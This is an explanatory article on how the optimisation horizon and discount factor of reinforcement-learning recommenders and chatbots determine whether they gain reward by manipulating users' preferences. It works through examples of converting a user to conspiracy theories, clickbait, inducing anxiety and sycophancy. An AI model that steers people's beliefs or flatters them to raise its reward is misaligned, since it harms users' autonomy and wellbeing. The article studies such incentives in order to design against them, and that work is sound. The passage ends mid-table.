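# How the optimisation horizon of a reinforcement-learning agent affects whether it manipulates its users' future preferences

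## Reward, discounting and users whose preferences change

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts repeatedly in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that produces the largest total. In a recommender system or a chatbot, the reward often depends on whether a user clicks, keeps watching or presses a thumbs-up button. Such an agent can get more reward by supplying what the user already likes, or by changing the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Which of the two produces more reward depends partly on how far into the future the training counts rewards.

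### The agent and its reward

At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The action yields a reward, which is a single number, and leads to a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

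For a video recommender, the state might be the user's watch history, the action might be the next video shown, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the reward can be the user's rating of that reply. In a talk titled *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Micah Carroll (2024) describes a similar set-up, which starts with a language model that has already had safety training and uses reinforcement learning to train it to get thumbs up from users. In both examples, the reward is the user's own reaction, and nobody else checks whether it was deserved.

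The designer chooses what counts as a step, such as one video, one reply or one day of use. A horizon of ten steps may therefore last a minute or ten days.

### Adding up reward over time

The simplest objective is the plain sum of rewards over H steps:

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}$$

Since outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts when training or planning selects the agent's behaviour. With H = 1 the agent is myopic, meaning that only the current step's reward counts.

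The more common objective has no sharp cut-off. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, gamma (γ), once for every step of delay, where gamma is a number from 0 to 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted total is finite even when the interaction never ends. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the same as it would over 1/(1 − γ) steps without discounting. This number of steps is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps matter.

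| gamma | effective horizon (steps) | weight of a reward 10 steps away | weight of a reward 100 steps away | steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 299 |

The last column uses a stricter definition from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which takes the horizon to be the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. With that fraction at 5%, the horizon is about three times as long as the rule of thumb gives. An agent with gamma = 0.9 therefore still gives some weight to rewards at the eleventh step, and even at the twentieth. Much more distant rewards count for very little. In an example from *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), a reward of 1 that lies a thousand steps ahead counts for about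 0.00004 at gamma = 0.99. If someone watches ten recommended videos a day and each video is one step, a thousand steps take a little over three months.

Changing gamma can change which action is best, even when nothing else changes. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give two small examples. In the first, the agent chooses between 10 points at once and a jackpot of 200 several steps later. At gamma = 0.4 the jackpot has a discounted value of 5.12, so the agent takes the 10 points; at gamma = 0.5 the value is 12.50, so it goes for the jackpot. In the second, the alternative to the immediate 10 points is a path that gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, with a discounted value of 50γ − 50γ². This exceeds 10 only when gamma is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it the loss that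 follows offsets too much of the gain. As the horizon lengthens, an agent can therefore start influencing its users and continue, as in the first example, or start and later stop, as in the second.

### What gamma stands for

Engineers often pick gamma because training works better at that value. Sometimes gamma expresses how much the designer cares about next month compared with today. It can also stand for uncertainty about when the interaction will end, since a reward that may never arrive deserves less weight. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, list all of these roles and add that the variance of a standard kind of learning update grows sharply as gamma approaches 1, which makes training slow and unstable. Pitis's axiomatic study *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the motivation for a fixed discount as historically practical,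 and points out that nobody has established it as a suitable model of human preferences.

Discounting has a practical role even when the true goal doesn't include it. According to *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, researchers who train neural networks by reinforcement learning nearly always discount even then. In one experiment in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm for continuous control failed on a task of finite length once gamma rose above 0.99, so the limit came from the algorithm rather than the task. Discounting can also help for a statistical reason. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several learning methods, lowering gamma is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, which discourages the learner from fitting noise. This helps most when data are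 scarce. It can therefore make sense to use one discount factor to judge the agent's performance and a lower one to plan with a model of the world that the agent has learned from few samples, as *POMRL* (2022) does.

For predicting how an agent will treat its users, the value of its discount factor, gamma, matters more than why that value was chosen. Many common algorithms learn a discounted value for each action and then take the action with the highest value. For these, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that gamma is more than a setting of the algorithm, because it "actually changes the problem being solved". An engineer who lowers gamma to stabilise training also changes how much the agent stands to gain from altering a user's tastes, even if unintentionally. Similarly, a gamma of 0.99 in a published system does not prove that its makers intended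 it to plan a hundred steps ahead.

### Three things called "horizon"

The word "horizon" has at least three meanings, which *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a theoretical paper by Marcus Hutter, distinguishes: a fixed lifetime, a window that moves forward with the agent, and a discount that gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

The lifetime is the length of the interaction. A user may stay with a video service for years, but a recommender trained to maximise only the next click is myopic that whole time.

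The moving window is the agent's planning depth, the number of steps ahead it computes each time it re-plans. An agent with a planning depth of five works out the next five steps, acts, and then works out five more from its new position. An agent with a shallow planning depth can still take the long term into account. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the rewards inside its window, then adds a learned estimate of the long-run value of the position near the window's end, which accounts for later rewards. In one test environment, agents with windows of five and nine steps converged to the same performance, though the nine-step agent got there sooner. Reducing such an agent's planning depth would leave its optimisation horizon roughly unchanged. Conversely, an agent may simulate a hundred steps but, with gamma near 0,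 give almost no weight to the later ones.

Discounting sets how much weight later rewards receive. An agent's influence on users depends on the optimisation horizon that results from discounting, the length of the interaction, and the span over which training or planning counts rewards. A reward affects the choice of behaviour only if the interaction lasts long enough to produce it and the training or planning counts it.

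"Effective horizon" usually means 1/(1 − γ). *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) instead uses the term for a measure, unrelated to γ, of how much data an algorithm needs to solve a given problem.

### When the user's preferences are among the things that change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. This is a strong assumption when the reward is a person's reaction, because people's reactions change and the agent's own actions can contribute to the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alongside the ordinary state, they add a variable, θ, for whatever in the user's mind determines how the user evaluates the agent's actions at a given moment. For convenience, θ can be called the user's "preference state", though it includes beliefs and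 moods as well as preferences. Each action moves the world to a new state and may also move the user to a new preference state.

Their running example is a user called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown such material at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same material at +100. The designer therefore has to decide whether to score the recommendation by Bob's initial preferences or his later ones.

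One answer is real-time reward, in which each step is scored by the preferences the user has at that step. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

where s is the state, a the action, the small numbers count the steps, and R with a theta below it is the score given by a user in that preference state. The number on the theta carries the whole difficulty. With the initial preference state in every term, each later step would answer to the person who first signed up, which brings troubles of its own (the system might hold users to views they have since outgrown). Real-time reward sounds like the more respectful choice. It is also what recommenders trained by reinforcement learning get by default, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because a click comes from the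 user of that moment and from no one else.

An action at one step can shift theta at the next, and the new theta determines the reward for whatever the agent does there. With H = 1 or gamma = 0, the sum excludes these later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by changing the user. With a longer horizon it can gain, provided that the extra reward from the changed user outweighs the reward given up to bring about the change. The agent can learn to do this by trial and error, without a theory of the user's mind or an explicit representation of theta, if users whom it has changed in a certain direction go on to click more.

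### Influence, side effects and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues count as influence any difference between how a user's preferences develop and how they would have developed had the agent done nothing. The definition is deliberately neutral, covering a good teacher as well as a casino. It also depends on a "do nothing" option that is easier to write down than to implement. For a video feed, doing nothing might mean showing an empty page or showing the newest videos in order of upload, and the two would leave viewers with different tastes.

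An objective has an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for it influences the user's preferences. If at least one optimal policy leaves those preferences on their natural course, there is no incentive, though an agent may still learn a policy that shifts them. Such a shift is a side effect that training could remove without reducing reward.

The definition is broader than earlier versions built on causal diagrams, as the paper notes, and it covers cases that many people would also call side effects. Suppose a listener already prefers jazz. The recommender plays jazz because it gets the click today, and a month of it deepens the taste. If every optimal policy plays jazz, then every optimal policy changes the listener, so even a myopic agent that gains nothing from the change meets the definition. Redoing the calculation with the user's preferences held fixed shows whether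 the agent's behaviour depends on changing them. The jazz recommender would behave as before, but the system that converts Bob would not, because it would lose 100 points on each recommendation if his preferences stayed the same. The horizon matters most directly in cases like Bob's, because the reward from changing a user comes later.

Manipulation is an objectionable kind of influence, but people disagree about how to define it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger sort the proposed definitions by the criteria of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

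The incentive criterion is met if the system's objective rewards the influence. A recommender, for instance, may gain from making its users more predictable. An incentive alone does not show that a system will influence its users, since an agent may never discover the behaviour that its objective would reward. The intent criterion does not require software to have a mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies these criteria to the European Union's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It uses a functional test of intent, which is met if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The test covers systematic changes and excludes those that happen by chance.

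Covertness is the oldest of the proposed criteria for manipulation and has the most problems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. This separates manipulation from honest argument and open threats, neither of which is hidden. But a person can see that a friend is trying to make them feel guilty and still give in. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, an overview of the philosophical theories, calls covertness too strict a requirement because clear cases of manipulation often lack it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy that is sometimes wrong.

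Harm seems the most practical criterion, but it is difficult to apply because the verdict depends on who judges it. Before watching the conspiracy videos, Bob would say that they would harm him, but afterwards he would give them 100 points.

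## Theory: when changing a user's preferences pays

One can work out when changing a user's preferences raises the agent's reward without settling whether the change harms the user. In the simplest case, the agent gives up some reward now and gets a little more at every later step. Whether its total reward rises then depends on how many later steps are included in the total.

### A cost now and a gain later

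Suppose an agent can either serve a user's present tastes or use one step to change them. If it changes them, it receives c less reward at that step than it would have by serving them. The user then reacts more favourably to what the agent supplies, so the agent receives g more reward at each later step. Because c and g are both differences from what the agent would have received anyway, the user's ordinary click rate does not affect the comparison.

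Over H steps the agent pays c once and collects g on each of the remaining H − 1 steps. The change pays if

$$(H-1)\,g > c$$

which is the same as saying that H must be greater than 1 + c/g. With discounting, the gain at the first later step has weight γ, the next has weight γ², and so on. If the interaction never ends, the gains add up to

$$\gamma g + \gamma^2 g + \gamma^3 g + \dots = \frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma}$$

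and the change pays if this total exceeds c. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γ gives

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Let c = 10 and g = 1, made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Without discounting, the agent breaks even at 11 steps and has a net gain from 12 onwards. With discounting, the threshold is γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, which is an effective horizon of 11 steps. The two break-even horizons agree for any c and g, because 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + c/g at the threshold.

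The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to g. A change that loses 1,000 points at first and then gains 100 per step has the same threshold as one that loses 10 and gains 1 per step. If c is negative because the influencing content earns more right away, as clickbait can, the change raises total reward even at horizon 1. The same arithmetic applies to influence that people welcome, such as a tutor's dull first lessons.

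### Changes that fade, fail or take time

Tastes often drift back. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of the extra reward that survives from one step to the next, so that the later steps yield g, then ρg, then ρ²g. The discounted gains now add up to γg/(1 − γρ), and the condition becomes

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{g+\rho c}$$

With c = 10, g = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the extra reward halves about every 14 steps. The threshold rises to 0.952, an effective horizon of 21 steps. With ρ = 0.9, the extra reward halves in just under seven steps and the change is never worthwhile. Even without discounting, the total gain approaches the cost of 10 but never exceeds it. More generally, if g/(1 − ρ) is no greater than c, a fading change isn't worthwhile at any horizon, however long.

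If an attempt to change a user succeeds only with probability p, and the agent can try again for the same loss of reward, then pg replaces g in the formula for a permanent change. If the change instead takes n steps, each of which reduces reward by c, and the gain starts only afterwards, then it is worthwhile only if γⁿ > c/(c + g).

| the change in the user (c = 10, g = 1) | gamma must exceed | effective horizon at the threshold |
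|---|---|---|
| permanent | 0.909 | 11 steps |
| permanent, but takes five steps at 10 each | 0.981 | 53 steps |
| permanent, but only one attempt in ten works | 0.990 | 101 steps |
| fades with ρ = 0.95 | 0.952 | 21 steps |
| fades with ρ = 0.9 | never pays | none |

An agent with gamma = 0.9 would not influence the user in any row. An agent with gamma = 0.99 would influence the user in three of the five rows, and its gamma would be just too low in the one-in-ten case.

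These figures assume the user stays forever. An early departure works like a shorter horizon. At gamma = 0.95, which is above the threshold for a permanent change, the user must still stay for at least 16 steps for the gains to make up for the loss.

The conditions describe the best available policy, which an agent in training may never find. Carroll and colleagues note that during training, an agent whose optimisation horizon is shorter than N steps can't reach an influence that takes N steps. Their paper includes a small model in which the horizon affects both whether the agent can complete the influence and whether doing so is optimal. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. The influence takes two steps at −10 points each, and every step after that earns 10. At a horizon of one step, the agent can't complete the influence. At two to four steps it can, but doing nothing earns more. At four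 steps, for example, the influence earns a total of 0 and doing nothing earns 4. At five steps the totals are 10 and 5, so influence becomes optimal.

### Bob's case in numbers

Carroll and colleagues call their general model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts: a set of world states, a set of preference states, a set of actions, a transition function, and a family of reward functions with one member for each preference state. The transition function,

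$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability that an action moves the world to a certain state and the user to a certain preference state. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one preference state.

For real-time reward, the preference state θ doesn't need separate notation, since the pair (s, θ) can serve as the ordinary state. Keeping θ separate lets a designer ask how the user in one preference state would rate events that happen in another. If no single policy is optimal for all the preference states that the user could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

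The paper's conspiracy example is ambiguous in this sense. The original Bob rates conspiracy material at −100 and being left alone at +10, while the converted Bob rates them at +100 and −100. The paper writes these rewards out for a second example, about a fitness app that nudges a tired user to exercise, and describes the two examples as mathematically identical. One exposure converts Bob, and one step in which the system does nothing returns him to his original preferences. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy material, and the converted Bob would want it to always show it.

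Real-time reward settles the matter by adding up whatever Bob says at each step:

| steps counted (H) | total if the system always shows conspiracies | total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Converting Bob is optimal at any horizon above two. The first exposure earns 110 points less than leaving Bob alone, and each later step earns 90 more, so by the general formula H must exceed 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2. With discounting, the threshold is γ = 0.55. A table in the paper's appendix lists this example among the influences that are optimal at every horizon, but the main text and the rewards contradict it.

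The agent needs foresight only to convert a user. If a myopic agent meets Bob when he already believes in conspiracies, it will keep showing them to him, because doing so immediately earns +100 and the alternative earns −100. Shortening the horizon of a system that has been running for years would therefore stop it from converting new users, but it would keep showing the same material to those it had already converted.

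The horizon in the table is the length of the whole interaction. If Bob stays indefinitely and the agent re-plans at every step, the planning depth determines whether it converts him. An agent with a planning depth of two, and no estimate of value beyond that window, compares 0 for converting him with 20 for not doing so at each step, so it never starts, even over a thousand steps. With a planning depth of three, it converts him immediately.

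### Adding up the scores of different selves

One could defend the system's choice on the grounds that, if the numbers are right, Bob ends up far more satisfied. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes a point from the converted Bob is worth the same as a point from the original Bob, and that one may add such points up over time. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

Letting the original Bob object more strongly doesn't solve the problem. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still yield more total reward over horizons of 13 steps or more. He could raise the penalty again for longer horizons, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep escalating without end. A system trained on clicks would give the original Bob even less say, since he can't use a click to show how strongly he objects to a future he hasn't yet seen.

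In another of the paper's examples, the original user gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the influenced user gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. The user prefers inaction by 5 points in either state, but the influenced user scores both actions 20 points higher. An agent that maximises real-time reward over two or more steps will therefore influence the user at every step except the last, even though the user never wants it to. The gain g comes from making the user a more generous rater, not from a better match between the user and the content. Lowering a viewer's standards would have this effect, and it would look the same in the reward signal as an improvement in the videos.

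### A general result for long horizons

To go beyond single examples, Carroll and colleagues need a precise version of the influence incentive. If the agent follows the do-nothing policy, written π_noop, the user's preferences will take some course, and the model gives a probability for every possible course. An objective creates an influence incentive if

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

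for every policy π* that is optimal for that objective. The word "every" matters at the break-even point. With c = 10 and g = 1, there is no incentive at exactly 11 steps, since leaving the user alone is then as good as the alternative.

Their Theorem 1 shows that real-time reward will create such an incentive in every problem of a certain class if the horizon is long enough. These problems are finite and deterministic, with exactly two preference states, an original one and an influenced one. The user's preferences change only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular state, which it can reach, and the change is permanent.

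The theorem also assumes that the change increases reward in the long run, measured as the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. Some policy must achieve an average with the influenced user that is more than ε higher than any policy can achieve while leaving the user alone, for some positive number ε.

The proof constructs a policy that beats every non-influencing one when the horizon H is long enough. This policy influences the user as quickly as possible, then collects the higher average reward. The steps before the change may go very badly, but the loss is a fixed amount. Spread over H steps, it shrinks towards zero as H grows, so the policy's long-run average is what it earns after the change. Each non-influencing policy has a long-run average that is lower by more than ε, so beyond some horizon its total reward is lower by more than εH. Because the problem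 is finite, Carroll and colleagues can choose one horizon long enough for this to hold for all such policies. Past that horizon, every optimal policy influences the user.

This is a more general form of the condition (H − 1)g > c, in which a fixed loss is weighed against a total gain that grows with the horizon. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it may need to be longer than any user stays. If the change loses 10 points and gains only 0.01 per step, H must exceed 1,001.

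The assumption that the user never changes back excludes Bob, who recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone. Converting him still increases the system's reward, which is consistent with the theorem because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. The assumption also excludes changes in preference that fade. At ρ = 0.95, a single influence uses 10 points and brings in 20 in total, but this net gain occurs only once, so its long-run average is zero. At ρ = 0.9, the long-run average is also zero, but there is no net gain at any horizon. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so for changes that wear off, we have to calculate the net gain from the points used, the points gained and how long the change persists.

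The other assumptions seem less serious. Chance mostly raises the threshold, as in the one-in-ten example. With more than two preference states, a user might change gradually, or the agent might have several influences to choose from, and the best of these could depend on the horizon. The profitability condition matters more, because the theorem assumes that the changed user is worth more on average forever, and this fails when influence eventually drives people away.

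### Two definitions of an incentive

The theorem's conclusion relies on a broad notion of incentive, which requires only that changed preferences accompany optimal behaviour. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proposed a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which requires the change to be a means of getting reward.

They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which nodes stand for the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and everything else that matters, and arrows run from causes to effects. In one of their examples, a system chooses posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the number of clicks, which is the utility. To test for an incentive on the opinions, imagine that the user sees the posts that the system actually chose, but holds the opinions that some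 other choice of posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks is different, control over the opinions is worth something to the system. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for all optimal policies π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where X_d is the value that X would have had under a different decision d, and both expectations take as given what the agent has observed.

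Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows whether an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same idea to what it calls delicate state, the parts of a situation that an agent should not use as a means to an end. If a delicate variable does not influence the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

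This definition excludes side effects, even those that all optimal policies produce. The myopic recommender that deepens a listener's taste for jazz has an influence incentive according to Carroll and colleagues, but no instrumental control incentive, because its immediate reward does not depend on the listener's future taste. Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour shifts people's preferences, the agent has an influence incentive under their definition, even though those preferences do not affect its objective.

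The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Take c = 10 and g = 1 again, with a horizon of five steps and a single decision at the start about whether to change the user. Changing the user would lose the agent 10 points and gain it only 4, so the best policy is to leave the user alone, and there is no influence incentive. But if the user's preferences changed without that loss, the agent would earn 4 more points. Control over them therefore matters to its utility, and there is an instrumental control incentive. The test of Everitt and colleagues is based on whether a change would be useful and leaves out what the agent would lose by making it. They acknowledge that results based on causal structure alone can't compare how strong different incentives are.

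A causal influence diagram shows only part of the horizon's effect. Cutting the horizon to a single step removes the later rewards from the diagram. If preferences change only after the current reward, no path then runs through them to the agent's utility, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. But the diagram shows that an incentive is possible whether the horizon is two steps or two hundred. Finding the horizon at which influencing preferences starts to increase the agent's total reward requires the actual rewards and transition probabilities, which the diagram leaves out.

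Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are harmless. Work in the causal tradition tends to assume that accidental changes are milder than those the objective rewards, but they point out that this assumption fails in a simulated recommender from that literature. The choice of definition also affects whether a remedy counts as removing the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of the user's actual clicks. This cuts the chain of arrows through the user's opinions, which removes the incentive under their definition. The incentive may remain under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the posts predicted to get the most clicks from the original user can still change that user.

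## Theory: when a longer horizon reduces harmful influence

The calculations so far favour short horizons, because the agent then has less time to recover the reward it gives up to change the user. Carroll and colleagues read a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues, along with *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, as advising designers to keep their systems myopic. But they also cite Everitt and colleagues and the paper on path-specific objectives, which give examples in which an agent with a single-step horizon already has an incentive to influence the user. They also cite a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender, in which Minmin Chen credited longer horizons with reducing clickbait.

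Part of the conflict comes from differences in how much a single step contains. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a system that chooses posts, one step includes both the change in the user's opinions and the resulting clicks. If a step is one video and the reward is the click on that video, any change in the user's taste comes too late to affect that step's reward. Advice to use a one-step horizon is therefore of little use until the designer has defined a step.

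Carroll and colleagues separate three effects of a longer horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible, including welcome ones such as teaching someone a difficult concept. Second, it gives more of them time to recover the reward they initially lose, as Bob's conversion does from the third step on. Third, it includes later losses of reward in the total, so influence that raises reward over a few steps may lower it over many. Only the third effect can make an agent give up an influence that it would have used at a shorter horizon.

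### Clickbait and its delayed cost

Clickbait is the standard example of delayed harm, because the click counts immediately but the loss of trust shows up later. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, describe how an attractive title or cover can trick a user into clicking on an item, which damages the user's trust in the system.

Carroll and colleagues turn this into a small model in which a recommender can show news or clickbait to a user who either trusts its recommendations or has become disillusioned with them. They treat news as the do-nothing option, on the somewhat arbitrary grounds that a site ranked by upvotes would show it by default. In an example with made-up numbers, a trusting user gives 5 points for news and 6 for clickbait. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions the user, who then gives 4.8 points for news and fewer for clickbait.

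An agent that re-plans at every step with a planning depth of one compares 6 points for clickbait with 5 for news and shows clickbait. With a planning depth of two, it compares whole plans. Clickbait followed by news earns 10.8 points, news twice earns 10, and news followed by clickbait earns 11. The last plan is best, so the agent shows news. At the next step the user still trusts the recommender, so the agent makes the same calculation and shows news again, and it keeps postponing the clickbait in this way. Greater depths lead to the same behaviour, because the best plan always puts the clickbait last. Carroll and colleagues report this pattern for their own version of the example: a re-planning agent chooses clickbait at depth one, and only for a user who isn't yet disillusioned, but never at any greater depth.

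An agent that plans a whole fixed-length episode shows news until the last step, when it shows clickbait because nothing after that step counts.

| agent | what it shows over ten steps | total reward |
|---|---|---|
| re-plans, depth 1 | clickbait once, then news nine times | 49.2 |
| re-plans, depth 2 or more | news ten times | 50 |
| plans one fixed ten-step episode | news nine times, then clickbait | 51 |

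A recommender seldom knows which visit will be a user's last. The problem matters more if training splits a long relationship into sessions of a set length and counts no reward after each session ends. The last step of every session then offers the same opportunity, and the user comes back the next day disillusioned.

Discounting gives yet another result. Clickbait now gains 1 point and loses 0.2 at each later step, so it pays if

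$$1 > \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which means that gamma must be below 1/1.2, or about 0.833, an effective horizon of six steps. At gamma = 0.5 the effective horizon is two steps, and the agent shows clickbait straight away. Yet the undiscounted agent with a planning depth of two never shows it. The difference lies in the cost of waiting. Putting the clickbait off by a step halves its value to the discounting agent and costs the other agent nothing. Two designers could both report "a horizon of two" and see opposite behaviour.

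The protection at depth two also depends on clickbait fooling each user only once. If every new clickbait headline fools the user again and takes another 0.2 points off each later step, the agent can no longer save a one-time gain for later by waiting. The re-planning agent then shows clickbait at every depth below six, and the agent with a fixed episode shows it in each of the last five steps.

### Costs that never reach the reward

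A longer horizon discourages clickbait when the agent optimises real-time reward, because the disillusioned user scores the later steps and gives fewer points. A designer worried about influence might instead score every step by the user's initial preferences, much as Everitt and colleagues suggest. This removes the reward for changing the user's preferences, but it also removes the penalty for disillusioning the user. The initial, trusting user would give clickbait 6 points and news 5, so clickbait wins at every step, however long the horizon. Carroll and colleagues obtain the same result for this objective in their own version of the example.

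Even with real-time reward, a longer horizon reduces harmful influence only if the harm changes what the user does. Clickbait can meet this condition, because people who feel cheated tend to click less. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) observes that many people seem to regret the time they spend on online platforms, despite the data and experiments used to improve their experience. It traces the problem to the assumption that what users do reveals what they want. If a viewer regrets every evening on a video service but still returns every evening, the reward never falls. A recommender with a one-year horizon would add up a year of high engagement, so the longer horizon would give it no incentive to change its recommendations.

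Sycophancy in language models, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues give it as an example of influence that a myopic objective can reward. A longer horizon might discourage it if users eventually notice and rate the system lower, but some users may enjoy it.

A short horizon can also leave an agent with no reason to avoid doing harm. In another example from the same paper, an assistant can make a man called Charlie anxious about dehydration. He drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, and his disappointment lowers his score by 1 point. If the assistant persuades him to aim for three, he drinks two and worries, and his score drops to −5. At a horizon of one step, the assistant gets the same reward whatever it does, because Charlie's present state already fixes the score for that step. By the paper's definition it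 has no influence incentive, but it also has no incentive to avoid frightening him. At horizons of two or more steps, his later scores count, so leaving him alone is optimal.

### Influence that pays only in the middle

At a given horizon, each kind of influence is either impossible for the agent, possible but suboptimal because it would yield less reward, or optimal. As the horizon grows, an influence that has become possible stays possible, but it can move back and forth between suboptimal and optimal. Carroll and colleagues expect many influences to go from impossible to suboptimal to optimal. Clickbait instead starts out optimal and becomes suboptimal.

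As the horizon grows, one example goes through the whole sequence and then reverses. Influencing the user takes two steps at −10 points each, as in the five-step example from the previous section, but the influenced user's reward now starts at 9 points and falls by one point at every step, eventually dropping below zero. A game that hooks its players and then bores them would follow roughly this pattern.

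| steps counted (H) | total with influence | total from doing nothing | best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not possible | 1 | do nothing |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | do nothing |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | do nothing |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | do nothing |

For two steps or more, the total with influence is

$$-20 + 9 + 8 + \dots + (12-H) = -\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41$$

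where the terms after −20 appear only from the third step on. This is a parabola that opens downwards, while the total from doing nothing rises in a straight line, so influence can overtake inaction and fall behind again. It becomes possible at two steps, optimal at six and unprofitable again at 16. Its lead peaks at 14 points, at horizons of 10 and 11 steps. (A summary table in the paper prints the later rewards one point lower than the worked calculation does. With those figures, influence would be strictly better only from 7 to 12 steps.)

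In the example, the agent can't change course after the first step, and this restriction matters a good deal. If the agent could go back to earning 1 point per step once the influenced user's reward had fallen to that level, it would keep its 14-point lead, and influence would be optimal at every horizon of six steps or more. The long horizon discourages this influence only because the agent can't escape the decline. A service that can drop a tactic just before it backfires, and easily win its users back, loses much less by using it.

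Influence can also raise an agent's total reward at short and long horizons but not at those in between. Suppose an influence gains 1 point at the first step, loses 5 at the second and gains 2 at every later step, as with a game that is fun on the first evening, frustrating on the second and a habit from then on. It raises total reward at a horizon of one step, lowers it at two and three, leaves it unchanged at four and raises it at every longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues omit this pattern from their list of possible sequences, although they intend the list to cover everything with up to four phases. They do include an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon but not at any even one, but they doubt that real influences alternate so often.

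### Two kinds of influence at once

A real system can influence people in several ways, each with its own horizon thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can use clickbait or encourage addictive use. It can discover clickbait with a horizon of one step, but learning to encourage addiction requires a longer horizon. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait may therefore give the recommender an incentive to encourage addiction, and shortening it again to prevent this may bring the clickbait back.

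Some intermediate horizons may reward neither clickbait nor permanent changes to users' preferences. The clickbait above gains 1 point now and loses 0.2 at each later step, so it raises the recommender's discounted return only when gamma is below 0.833. Suppose the recommender can also permanently change a user's preferences, losing c = 10 points now and gaining g points at each later step. If g = 1, this change raises the return only when gamma is above 0.909. Neither kind of influence raises the return between these two thresholds, which correspond to effective horizons of 6 and 11 steps. If g = 5, the change raises the return whenever gamma is above 0.667, so at least one kind of influence raises the return at every gamma.

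| gamma | clickbait | preference change, g = 1 | preference change, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
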